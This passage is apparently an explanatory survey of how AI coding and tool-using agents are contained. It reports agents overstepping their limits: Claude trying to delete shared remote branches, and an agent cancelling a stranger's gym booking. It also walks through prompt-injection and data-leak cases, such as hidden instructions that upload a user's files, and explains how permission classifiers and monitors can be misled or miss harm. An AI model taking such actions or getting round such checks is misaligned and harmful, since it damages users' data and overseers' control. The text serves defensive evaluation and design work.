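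Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the leak, either by keeping the credentials out of reach or by blocking the connection. Under the sandbox's current defaults, a command could have read the file, and the connection would have triggered a prompt, which an employee who trusted the original email might well have approved too. A strict allowlist refuses unknown hosts without asking, so it would not have depended on the employee's judgment.

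The exercise also created a risk, because staff shared the working prompt in the company's internal chat, which other agents read. After someone there pointed this out, Anthropic added a distinctive marker to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Models that approve commands

A sandbox reduces the number of questions but still leaves some for a person to answer. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model answers them instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original version:

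1. Tools that only read or search run without a check. So do actions that the user has allowed through a narrow rule. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to let any code run.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because developers can review and undo them through version control.
3. The second model, a classifier, examines everything else before it runs. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, a slower second stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision.
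4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the tools' results. Claude's explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and instructions hidden in a web page do not reach it directly. A separate check scans the tools' results for such instructions before Claude reads the results, and adds a warning if it finds any.

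Anthropic tested auto mode on real tool calls by its employees, on invented attempts to leak data, and on real actions it calls "overeager", in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In one incident of this kind, Claude was asked to "clean up old branches" and tried to delete shared branches on a remote server.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
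|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to accidents but also the least certain, because it is based on only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. This is the same gap between permissions and scope, except that a model now determines what the user's request covers.

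Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic considered auto mode a large improvement for people who had turned all checks off, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully reviewed every action. Its later study with 1,053 testers suggests that few people review that carefully. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in that study, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed.

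Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because a model graded the harm.

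Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied harder test cases by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of them to improve its classifier, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier also caught about half of those it had previously missed.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios for Anthropic, ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the models provided most of the resistance.

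Since August 2026, auto mode has also had a category of actions, including sending code or secrets to outside services, that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. In principle, this covers attacks like the credentials exercise, in which the user's apparent consent was the problem. But the rule works only if a model recognises the leak, so it is less dependable than blocking the connection. Anthropic describes the classifier as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary.

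OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, examines only requests that need approval, mostly commands that would leave the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way to proceed in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

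On synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections designed to run remote code, expose secrets or upload data. OpenAI's test cases differ from Anthropic's, so these rates do not show which product is safer. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer. They also caution that the reviewer does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

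By December 2026, Claude Code and Codex had different default protections. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode, while the command sandbox remains optional. By default, therefore, a model checks commands that run with the user's full rights. Codex starts with its sandbox on and asks the user before letting a command outside it, unless someone turns on Auto-review.

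## Permissions on tools and APIs in the agent runtime, 2024 to 2026

When Claude Code or Codex runs a shell command, most of the effects happen on a computer whose kernel can block them. An agent that manages email changes data on the mail provider's servers. The local kernel handles only an encrypted connection to the provider, which looks much the same whether the agent is reading a newsletter or forwarding the whole inbox to a stranger. A sandbox can allow or block the connection, but blocking it also stops the agent's useful work.

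Tallam and Miller (2025) argue against relying on sandboxes alone in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, because if a sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still leak data in a plausible message. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) treat kernel mechanisms such as seccomp as a way to enforce decisions. A separate layer with a record of the user's purpose and authority must first make those decisions.

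That layer can sit in the agent runtime, in an egress proxy that can decrypt the traffic, or at the online service. The service makes the final decision and can check who owns the data, but it usually has no record of the agent's task.

Some services do not even check who owns a record before an agent changes it. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) describes an agent that cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class for its user. The user had legitimately given the agent access to the booking service, but the service did not check whose reservation the agent was cancelling. A tighter sandbox would not have helped, because the agent stayed within its sandbox and its permission covered only which service it could call, not whose bookings it could change.

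### AIOS and IsolateGPT

AIOS, a research system from 2024, is structured like an operating system. Agents request access to models, memory, storage and tools from a central server through calls modelled on system calls, and the server schedules the requests. Zou and colleagues, who propose a rival design, examined AIOS's code and documentation and report that the permission manager was only a stub and that the server did not authenticate callers. Agents running inside the server also shared its memory, so they could bypass the calls. AIOS mainly scheduled many agents' work and was not a reference monitor.

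According to *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), IsolateGPT, also from 2024, isolates applications from one another and asks the user to confirm potentially dangerous operations, such as communication between applications or irreversible actions. In effect, the user sets the policy one answer at a time. The check is in the right place, but it depends on the user's attention, which approval prompts wear down in coding agents.

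### Progent: rules on tool names and arguments

Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, checks an agent's tool calls against a set of rules before they reach the tools. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids matching calls. "Forbid" rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Ordinary code makes this decision, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

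Since few users would write such rules for every task, a language model writes them. In the researchers' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that has arrived by email:

1. The policy model reads the user's request and the list of tools. Its first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The to-do list tells the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy model proposes permission to read email and post to Slack. This widens the agent's access, so it needs approval.
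3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The policy model now limits Slack messages to that recipient, and this change takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an explanation.
5. The agent posts the summary and finishes the original task.

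Steps 2 and 3 need a reliable way to tell whether a new policy widens or narrows access. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning it allows nothing the old policy refused. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that P′ would allow and P would not. If it finds any, the change is an expansion. An email containing injected instructions may cause the policy model to propose more access, but the proposal cannot take effect without approval.

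The approver can be a person or a setting that either accepts all expansions or rejects them all. After blocking a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message. The default message contains the reason for the block and an instruction to try other tools or arguments.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks in which some of the data contains injected instructions. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in the number of tasks completed. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Many of the attacks that still succeeded there involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

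In these tests, the approver accepted every expansion, to simulate a careless user, so the guarantee that access cannot grow without approval did not contribute to the results. They depended on the policy model proposing sensible rules, even after it had read untrusted data. When Progent kept the first policy unchanged throughout each AgentDojo task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none did. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a person would have had few requests to review.

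*SecureClaw* (2026) reran Progent on 629 AgentDojo attacks, and at least 20 succeeded, or about 3%. The rerun used adapted code and came from the developers of a competing system, who had an interest in the outcome, but it suggests that the 1.0% figure depends on the set-up.

Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as a product page that leads a shopping agent to choose one legitimate item over another. It also does not check the agent's written answers. Developers can add it to the runtime or place it as a proxy in front of MCP servers, but the proxy does not cover tools built into the agent.

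### One rule, two calls

Suppose a user asks an agent to email Alice the time of Thursday's meeting. A rule for the mail tool might look like this:

```
allow send_email
  when every address in recipients, cc and bcc is alice@example.com
  and attachments is empty
otherwise block, and return "This task may email only Alice."
```

The agent first calls `send_email` with Alice as the only recipient and the text "We meet at 3 pm on Thursday." Both conditions hold, so the runtime sends the message.

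The agent then reads a calendar entry that contains an injected instruction. Its next call has the same recipient and text, but adds an outsider's address to the `bcc` field, which would send that person a hidden copy. The first condition fails, so the runtime returns the error and nothing reaches the mail service.

A rule that checked only `recipients` would have allowed both calls. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports a similar gap in a gate that checks tool arguments. The gate looked for singular field names such as "recipient" and "to", but AgentDojo's mail tool uses `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`. In 576 banking tests, the gate still reduced successful attacks from 4.3% to 0.5%, while completed tasks fell from 86.6% to 79.7%. The three attacks that succeeded despite the gate all changed the user's password, which a rule about recipients would not prevent.

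In the same tests, filtering out whole tools instead of checking their arguments stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks. Rules on arguments take more work to write, but they can leave a tool usable.

The mail rule also allows any text in the message, so the agent could send Alice the user's medical records. To prevent this, the runtime needs to track where the text came from and who may read it, because a list of allowed addresses restricts only the recipients.

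### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, attaches this information to the data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design, which builds on Simon Willison's proposal to separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. Suppose the user wants to message Bob, whose address appears somewhere in a chat channel:

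1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the chat messages, finds Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. To find the address, the interpreter passes the chat messages to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an email address.
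4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before the message goes out, a policy for the mail tool examines the arguments and their labels. It allows or refuses the call and gives a reason.

An instruction hidden in the chat cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads the chat. It may still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, but the label shows that the address came from an untrusted source, so the policy can block its use. A policy can also protect the medical records by comparing the permitted readers listed in their label with the message's recipients.

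Developers have to write each tool's policy as a Python function. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security start-up, warn that an organisation with hundreds of APIs could end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. The second model also adds cost and delay.

In tests, CaMeL has stopped attacks very well, but its protections have often kept the agent from completing its task. Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo. In the rerun reported in *SecureClaw*, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks run without an attack, compared with 59 for Progent. The set-ups differed, so neither completion rate is a fixed property of the design.

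*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) helps to separate the effects of CaMeL's two parts by testing it with and without the policy checks. Without the checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model, even though the planner and the reader were still separate. With the checks, every attack failed, but so did many legitimate tasks. Protecting the plan is therefore not enough if an attacker can still choose the data that goes into it.

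Some apparent failures come from how the benchmark scores attacks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tests a related system that uses a programming language's type checker to control data. The system blocked every injection except one, in which an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in some reviews. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counted the quotation as a successful attack. CaMeL's original evaluation had a similar case.

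The problem is harder when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a list of payments to make. An attacker who can edit the document can then choose the payment, and the agent is still doing what the user asked. CaMeL's threat model excludes this attack. Progent would ask for approval if the document required new permissions, but the user would still have to judge the request.

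CaMeL also trusts the user's prompt, so it would not by itself detect an attack like Anthropic's credentials exercise, in which the employee pasted the attacker's instructions. Lampson's covert channels also remain possible. Tallam and Miller point out that the number of times a program repeats a harmless request can reveal a secret, even if every request is permitted.

### Checking the plan before it starts

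CaMeL checks policies at each tool call, so a long task may fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues consider a company whose rules require approval from the incident response team before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If an agent's plan omits the approval, CaMeL may spend a long time analysing an alert before it blocks the disconnection.

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, examines the plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of possible states and steps, then searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planning model, which can add the missing approval and try again. The rules can cover a whole run, for example by requiring that every open incident ticket eventually closes. CaMeLoT does not predict how many times a loop will repeat, so it may reject some safe plans. CaMeL still checks the actual values when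 the plan runs.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that act by writing code. A compiler checks each piece of code before it runs, and the code can use only the functions and data available at that point in the surrounding program. If the program provides no function for network access, the code cannot use the network. An optional second check controls how data and access rights can pass between functions.

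LACUNA also prevents partial changes from code that fails its checks, because it checks the code before running it. In one example, a model writes code that subtracts 50 from an account balance but returns the wrong type of result. The compiler rejects all of the code, so the balance does not change, and the model receives the error and tries again. LACUNA completed 76.0% of 392 tasks, about the same as an ordinary agent. This shows that the checks need not make an agent less useful, but it does not measure resistance to attacks.

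### Agentao and AgentKernel

Agentao, from researchers at Chinese public security institutes, is a runtime that developers can build into their own applications. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe tool calls as proposals from the model that the surrounding application has to authorise. The runtime allows a call, refuses it or asks for confirmation. It checks in this order:

1. Built-in safety rules refuse certain dangerous actions outright.
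2. In read-only mode, the runtime refuses any tool that can change something.
3. Restrictions for the current run can refuse further calls.
4. Rules from the user or the application apply next, followed by those of the chosen permission mode. The first matching rule decides.
5. If no rule matches, the tool's own settings determine whether to ask for confirmation.

After refusing an action, Agentao sends the model a message telling it not to attempt the same action by other means. Progent's default message encourages the model to try other tools. Agentao's wording is more cautious, but the model may ignore the message in either system.

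One of Jin and colleagues' examples is an agent that answers customer support tickets. It can look up a customer and draft a reply freely, but the sample rule lets it send the reply only if a "confidence" value is at least 0.9. The model supplies that value as an argument of the call, so a model following an injected instruction could supply a high number. A stronger condition would have the runtime check that the recipient's address matches the one on the ticket.

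Distinguishing reads from changes also depends on accurate tool descriptions. Anthropic warns that a remote tool can change its behaviour after a user approves it. Agentao records permission decisions and tool calls, which helps people reconstruct what happened. However, Anthropic notes that the log of a successful leak may show only an authorised call. Jin and colleagues have not published measurements of how well Agentao enforces its rules or how much it slows an agent down.

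AgentKernel, from Zou and colleagues, is a broader proposal. The developer declares the most that an agent may ever do, the operator who deploys it grants some of that, and the current context can restrict it further. The agent gets only the permissions that all three allow:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

AgentKernel first checks each tool call against fixed rules, and a language model or a person may examine unclear cases. AgentKernel then uses the operating system to limit what the resulting process can do. Afterwards, it compares the agent's stated plan with a record of its actions, which can reveal steps the agent claimed but did not take.

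The intersection matters when several people set rules. Suppose an employer lets agents read every calendar in the company, but a task requires only the user's own. In Progent, an explicit "allow" from a higher-priority policy ends the check, so a rule for the task cannot narrow the agent's access. Agentao avoids this problem for restrictions on the current run because it checks them before the application's rules. Under AgentKernel's formula, the agent could read only the user's calendar. However, if one party forgets to allow a legitimate action, the formula blocks it.

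AgentKernel's guarantees depend on an agent having no way to reach models, tools and storage except through three controlled interfaces. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard to ensure in practice, and the system's speed and security have yet to be tested under realistic conditions.

| Design | Who writes the rules | When the main check happens | What follows a refusal | Attack tests |
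|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model for each task, plus optional fixed rules from people | At each tool call | An explanation, a question to the user or a stop | 1.0% succeeded on AgentDojo, but at least 3% in a rerun |
| CaMeL | Developers, with a function for each tool | At each tool call in a plan written beforehand | The policy gives a reason | None of 629 succeeded in a rerun |
| Agentao | The application's developer or user | At each tool call | A message against trying another route | None published |
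| AgentKernel | The developer and the operator, with limits from context | At the tool call, then while the process runs | A blocked call or a paused process | None published |

### Credentials, tokens and delegation

A rule for the mail tool does not stop an agent that can find the mailbox password and contact the service from a shell command, because the runtime receives a shell call, to which the mail rule does not apply. Keeping credentials outside the sandbox prevents this. In the cloud version of Claude Code, for example, a proxy checks each request before attaching the user's GitHub credential.

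Some programs inside a sandbox still need to identify themselves to a service, and they can do so with a token instead of the user's password. A token is a piece of data that proves the holder's right to do certain things. Claude Cowork's virtual machine receives a single-session token with reduced rights, which Anthropic can revoke without cancelling the user's own access.

CoSAI recommends credentials that cover a single task and expire when it ends. Expiry limits how long a stolen token is useful, but an attacker may need only seconds, so the token's scope matters at least as much. CoSAI also recommends that each permission specify who is acting, what they may do, to which resource and under what conditions. Under such a permission, the gym agent could have canceled only its own user's bookings.

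Many agents also hand part of their work to other agents. Suppose an agent is allowed to read the user's calendar and email Alice until 5 pm, and it asks a second agent to find a free hour. The second agent needs to read the calendar but has no reason to send email. If it receives a copy of the first agent's token, an injected instruction in a calendar entry could make it email Alice.

When one agent delegates to another, Zou and colleagues require the second agent's permissions to be a subset of the first's (S_child ⊆ S_parent). Trusted software checks this before creating the second agent's credential. That credential cannot outlast the first agent's, and revoking the first agent's credential revokes every credential that descends from it. When agents from two organisations work together, their shared token covers only actions that both agents are allowed to take.

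This rule prevents permissions from growing along a chain, but it doesn't ensure the first grant was sensible. It also requires services to support narrow permissions. If a mail provider offers only full access to a mailbox, no token can limit an agent to emailing Alice. CoSAI recommends refusing the delegation if a service cannot enforce the narrower limits. A less strict alternative is to keep the broad token in the proxy and have the proxy enforce those limits.

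Sharma and Shah add that each action should carry a record of the delegation behind it, because an ordinary log can list every call without showing who authorised each one. It is also unsettled whose identity an agent should use. Anthropic suggests that an agent may use its own identity combined with permissions inherited from the user.

### When data left through an approved domain

An outside researcher's report to Anthropic showed the risk of a network rule that checks only the destination. Claude Cowork's virtual machine had to contact Anthropic's API for the product to work, so the egress proxy's allowlist included that address. The API also lets customers upload files to their accounts.

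In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a credential for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the credential to upload them to that account. The proxy let the traffic through because the destination was on its allowlist. The virtual machine worked as designed but did not prevent the upload.

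Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as a grant of every function anyone can reach at that address, though it previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. Whoever approves a domain therefore needs to consider who runs it, what people can do there, and with whose account.

Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy inside the virtual machine, which passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the token the company issued for that session. The proxy therefore rejects requests that use a credential supplied in a file. Anthropic put this check in the virtual machine because its servers could not tell Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

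The fix relies on Anthropic running both the agent and the service. For another company's service, an operator would need a similar way to tie each request to the user's own account. Anthropic also observes that its own custom proxy failed, while the standard isolation software held. Each new proxy that checks permissions is also security software and needs the same scrutiny as the sandbox around it.

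## Deciding on individual system calls while the agent runs, 2026

A tool call reveals little about what a shell command will do, so a useful check has to wait until the command's programs make system calls. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex check at that point, but mostly against rules set before the command started. Two systems from 2026, Sandlock and AgentBouncer, make some decisions only when a program makes a system call.

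### Why rules written in advance fall short

An agent decides what to run as it works, so nobody can list its actions beforehand. Wang and Zheng, who built Sandlock, give the example of an agent that needs the network to install packages but may not need it afterwards to run a project's tests. A single set of rules has to allow or refuse network access for the whole run.

The same action can also be right for one task and wrong for another. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, consider an agent that adds a line to the file that sets up each new terminal window. The edit is necessary if the user asked for a change to the terminal's settings, but suspicious if the user asked for a correction to the project's documentation. Joos and Pradel argue that fixed rules for such open-ended work are too loose, too tight or both.

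In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often rules depend on context. They found 1,361 rules in the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 64 popular projects. Software could check 1,127 of these by examining files, commands or connections. Only 26.4% of the checkable rules spelled out every command and path. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on the current task, as with a ban on updating packages "without approval".

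Many of these rules concern good working habits, not security, and the researchers favoured projects about AI agents, so the exact shares may differ elsewhere. Still, most of the rules needed someone or something to interpret them before a kernel could enforce them.

### Sandlock: the kernel first, then a supervisor

Sandlock, from May 2026, divides the work by when the answer becomes available. If a rule's answer is known before a program starts, the kernel enforces it. If the answer depends on a value that exists only at the time of the call, a supervisor outside the sandbox decides. A command starts like this:

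1. Sandlock creates a child process for the command.
2. The child applies Landlock rules to itself, which limit the folders and TCP ports it can use.
3. It then loads a seccomp filter. The filter blocks some system calls outright, marks others for the supervisor and lets the rest through.
4. The child waits until the supervisor is ready, and only then runs the command.
5. When the command makes a marked call, the kernel pauses it and the supervisor allows it, refuses it or carries out the operation itself.

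Sandlock blocks anything that neither the kernel nor the supervisor can check reliably. For example, the supervisor may need to examine the arguments of a program that is about to start. Another thread could change those arguments after the check, so Sandlock first freezes every process and thread that shares the memory. Some Linux systems don't allow this, and on those Sandlock blocks the program from starting. Sandlock also does not run on kernels older than Linux 6.12, which lack some of the Landlock features it needs. By contrast, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox if a component is missing.

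This caution is necessary because Sandlock relies on seccomp user notification, which the Linux manual describes as "explicitly not intended as a method implementing security policy". The danger is the gap between check and use that Garfinkel described, which Sandlock avoids by having the supervisor itself make the network connections it checks and by leaving file path checks to Landlock.

### Network destinations and web requests

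A Sandlock rule can name a host, a port and a protocol. Sandlock looks up each permitted host name once, at the start, and keeps the resulting addresses for the whole run, so an attacker who later changes the address behind a name cannot redirect the program. But users cannot write a single rule that covers every host under a domain, because Sandlock has to know each address in advance. When a policy restricts only TCP ports, Landlock enforces it without involving the supervisor.

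Rules can also restrict web requests by their method, host and path. For example, a developer could let a program read from one part of a service but not send anything to it. To enforce these rules, the supervisor redirects the connection to a local proxy, which reads the request before forwarding it. In the Claude Cowork leak, such a rule could in principle have allowed requests to the model through Anthropic's API while refusing file uploads to the same address.

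Sandlock can inspect encrypted traffic only if the program accepts its certificate, and in the May paper users have to turn this on. The conference programme for a 2026 talk by Wang calls this inspection "zero-config", which suggests it has become easier to set up.

### Reversible changes and changing permissions

Sandlock can also let a command change files without touching the originals. The supervisor redirects each write to a separate folder. When the command reads a file, it gets the changed version if there is one and the original otherwise. At the end, the user or the agent runtime can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. In a trial run, the user can preview what a command would change.

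This protects against mistakes that no access rule would catch, such as an agent deleting the wrong files in a folder it is allowed to edit. But someone or something still has to judge the changes, and people may approve them as carelessly as they approve prompts. Sandlock also can't take back anything a program has sent over the network. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until someone accepts the rest of the work, but they have not built this.

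To change permissions during a run, a developer can give Sandlock a small function that receives certain system calls as they happen. The function can allow or refuse a call, mark it for later review, or tighten the rules for the rest of the run. In the earlier example, it could withdraw network access when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on a program's name to contain hostile code, because names are easy to change. They use the name to decide when to tighten the rules, and the tightened rules then apply whatever the program is called.

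Sandlock also lets a developer divide a task into stages with different permissions. The most dangerous combination is access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside, which Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". A developer can put the private data in a stage with no network access and pass only that stage's output to one that can use the network. This resembles CaMeL's separation of models, but the kernel enforces it between processes. A compromised first stage can still control what it passes on, and the developer has to divide the task sensibly.

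### Sandlock's measurements

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a laptop-class processor. It added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, bringing the total to about 6. Docker took roughly 44 times as long. The difference matters because agents may run dozens of short commands a minute. The Redis database ran at its normal speed in Sandlock, within the variation between runs, but at about 76% of that speed in Docker.

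The supervisor takes longer than the kernel to decide on a system call. When the supervisor had to handle every message between two small programs, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. A request to an online service takes at least a tenth of a second, so the added delay is tiny by comparison.

The evidence on security is more limited. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders and connecting to a host that was not on the allowlist, and Sandlock gave the intended result each time. The checks show that Sandlock enforces the rules it is given, but they do not test it against an attacker or show that developers will write good rules. Wang and Zheng call their evaluation preliminary, and Wang founded the company that develops Sandlock.

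Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel, Sandlock's supervisor and the agent runtime can be trusted. They exclude from their threat model attacks on the kernel, side channels (indirect leaks through effects such as timing) and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. They recommend using a small virtual machine instead of Sandlock when customers who may be hostile share a machine.

### AgentBouncer: a model judges the remaining calls

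Sandlock leaves it to a developer to decide which calls are acceptable. AgentBouncer, which Joos and Pradel introduced in November 2026, gives the unsettled cases to a language model called the arbiter. When a tool makes a system call that involves files, programs, processes or the network, AgentBouncer follows these steps:

1. The kernel pauses the call. AgentBouncer reduces it to a simple request, such as "write to this file".
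2. AgentBouncer checks whether the arbiter has already decided on the same request during this run. If so, that decision applies again.
3. Otherwise, it looks for a preset rule. The standard profile has 60 rules, all of which allow something, such as running the system's own programs. Users can add rules that refuse.
4. If no preset rule applies, AgentBouncer checks whether the arbiter has extended an earlier approval to everything in the same folder or under the same web address.
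5. If the request is still undecided, the arbiter allows or refuses it and gives a one-sentence reason.

The arbiter checks whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. It should refuse an unsafe request even if the task seems to need it, and allow a request that is safe and clearly necessary. When the need is unclear, it can still allow the request, but only with greater certainty that the request is safe. This lets the agent explore, for example by writing a temporary script to try out an idea.

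The arbiter receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the request itself. It does not receive tool output, which may contain an attacker's instructions.

When the arbiter refuses a call, the call returns a permission error, but the rest of the tool can keep running. After the tool finishes, AgentBouncer reports the refusals to the agent. In one of Joos and Pradel's tests, a tool checked a proposed code change, which was its stated purpose, but also tried to delete a system file. AgentBouncer refused only the deletion, and the agent finished its work.

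AgentBouncer blocks direct outside network connections and uses an egress proxy that can decrypt web requests, so the arbiter can examine the full web address and any data the program is trying to send.

The order of the steps saves time and money. A typical task led to 28,167 decisions, of which preset rules settled 96.69% and saved decisions another 3.28%. On average, only 7.8 decisions per task reached the arbiter. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending every request to the model would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task.

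### The test with 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel combined harmful goals with tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with hidden tests for checking the solutions. They adapted 85 goals from *RedCode* (2024), a benchmark of risky code. The goals fall into 17 categories, including stealing data, damaging files and taking remote control of the computer. Each goal reached the agent in four ways, which gave 340 attacks:

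- **Prompt injection:** text added to the task tells the agent to run a harmful command.
- **Malicious tool:** a tool does what its description promises, and something harmful as well.
- **Poisoned environment:** a harmful script is already on the computer, and text in the task tells the agent to run it.
- **Poisoned repository:** the project contains harmful code that runs during ordinary work, such as testing.

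Without supervision, 338 of the 340 attacks succeeded (99.41%), compared with 36 (10.59%) with AgentBouncer. Of those 36, 13 used poisoned environments, 11 used prompt injections, six used malicious tools and six used poisoned repositories.

The agent remained useful. In runs without an attack, it solved 72.94% of the tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without supervision. There were only 85 tasks, so the difference is about one task and is no evidence that AgentBouncer helps. AgentBouncer issued at least one refusal in 3.42% of harmless tool calls but caused only 0.25% of them to fail, because many programs continue after a permission error. For example, a command that lists files can show a user's ID number if it can't look up the name.

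AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds and $0.0036 to each task. The cost is negligible, but the delay is substantial for someone waiting, because the unsupervised agent needed only about a minute.

Joos and Pradel ran the same test on six baselines, one of which was the unsupervised agent:

| Defence | What it examines | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack | Harmless tool calls that failed because of it |
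|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.41% | 71.47% | None |
| Llama Guard on prompts | The initial prompt | 84.12% | 75.29% | None |
| DRIFT | The plan and tool calls | 83.53% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, by fixed rules | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| Llama Guard on tool calls | Each tool call | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
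| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they happen | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |

### Why watching tool calls misses harm

Llama Guard is Meta's model for classifying text as safe or unsafe. When it examined only the initial prompt, it caught some injections but could not detect a harmful tool or project. When it examined every tool call, it stopped almost as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only because it refused most of the agent's work, and the agent solved just one of 85 tasks. A low attack success rate therefore means little without the task completion rate.

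*DRIFT* (2025) uses one model to plan the agent's steps and another to compare each tool call with the plan. A third removes instructions from the agent's memory if they conflict with the user's request. In Joos and Pradel's test, 34.12% of prompt injections and all the other attacks succeeded against DRIFT. A call to a malicious tool can fit the plan and look exactly like a call to a legitimate one, so no classifier can tell the two apart from the call alone.

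Fixed rules have the same difficulty. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets developers write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule might pause a bank transfer, check whether the recipient is a family member and ask the user if not. In the paper's own test on RedCode, AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe code. In Joos and Pradel's test, it stopped most prompt injections, but 89.41% of the malicious tools succeeded because their calls matched no rule.

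Part of the difference comes from the tests. Wang and colleagues gave their agent openly risky instructions, so the danger was visible in the code it wrote. Programs that matched a rule paused for inspection, and the researchers made the final decision themselves. Joos and Pradel replaced this inspection with an automatic refusal and translated the rules from Python to shell commands. One broad rule blocked every use of Python, which stopped all the poisoned environments and most of the poisoned repositories but also prevented the agent from running ordinary tests.

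DRIFT also had to be adapted, because its developers designed it for agents with a few predefined tools. The table therefore compares these designs on one demanding kind of work, and they may do better on the work they were built for.

### Why reacting afterwards can be too late

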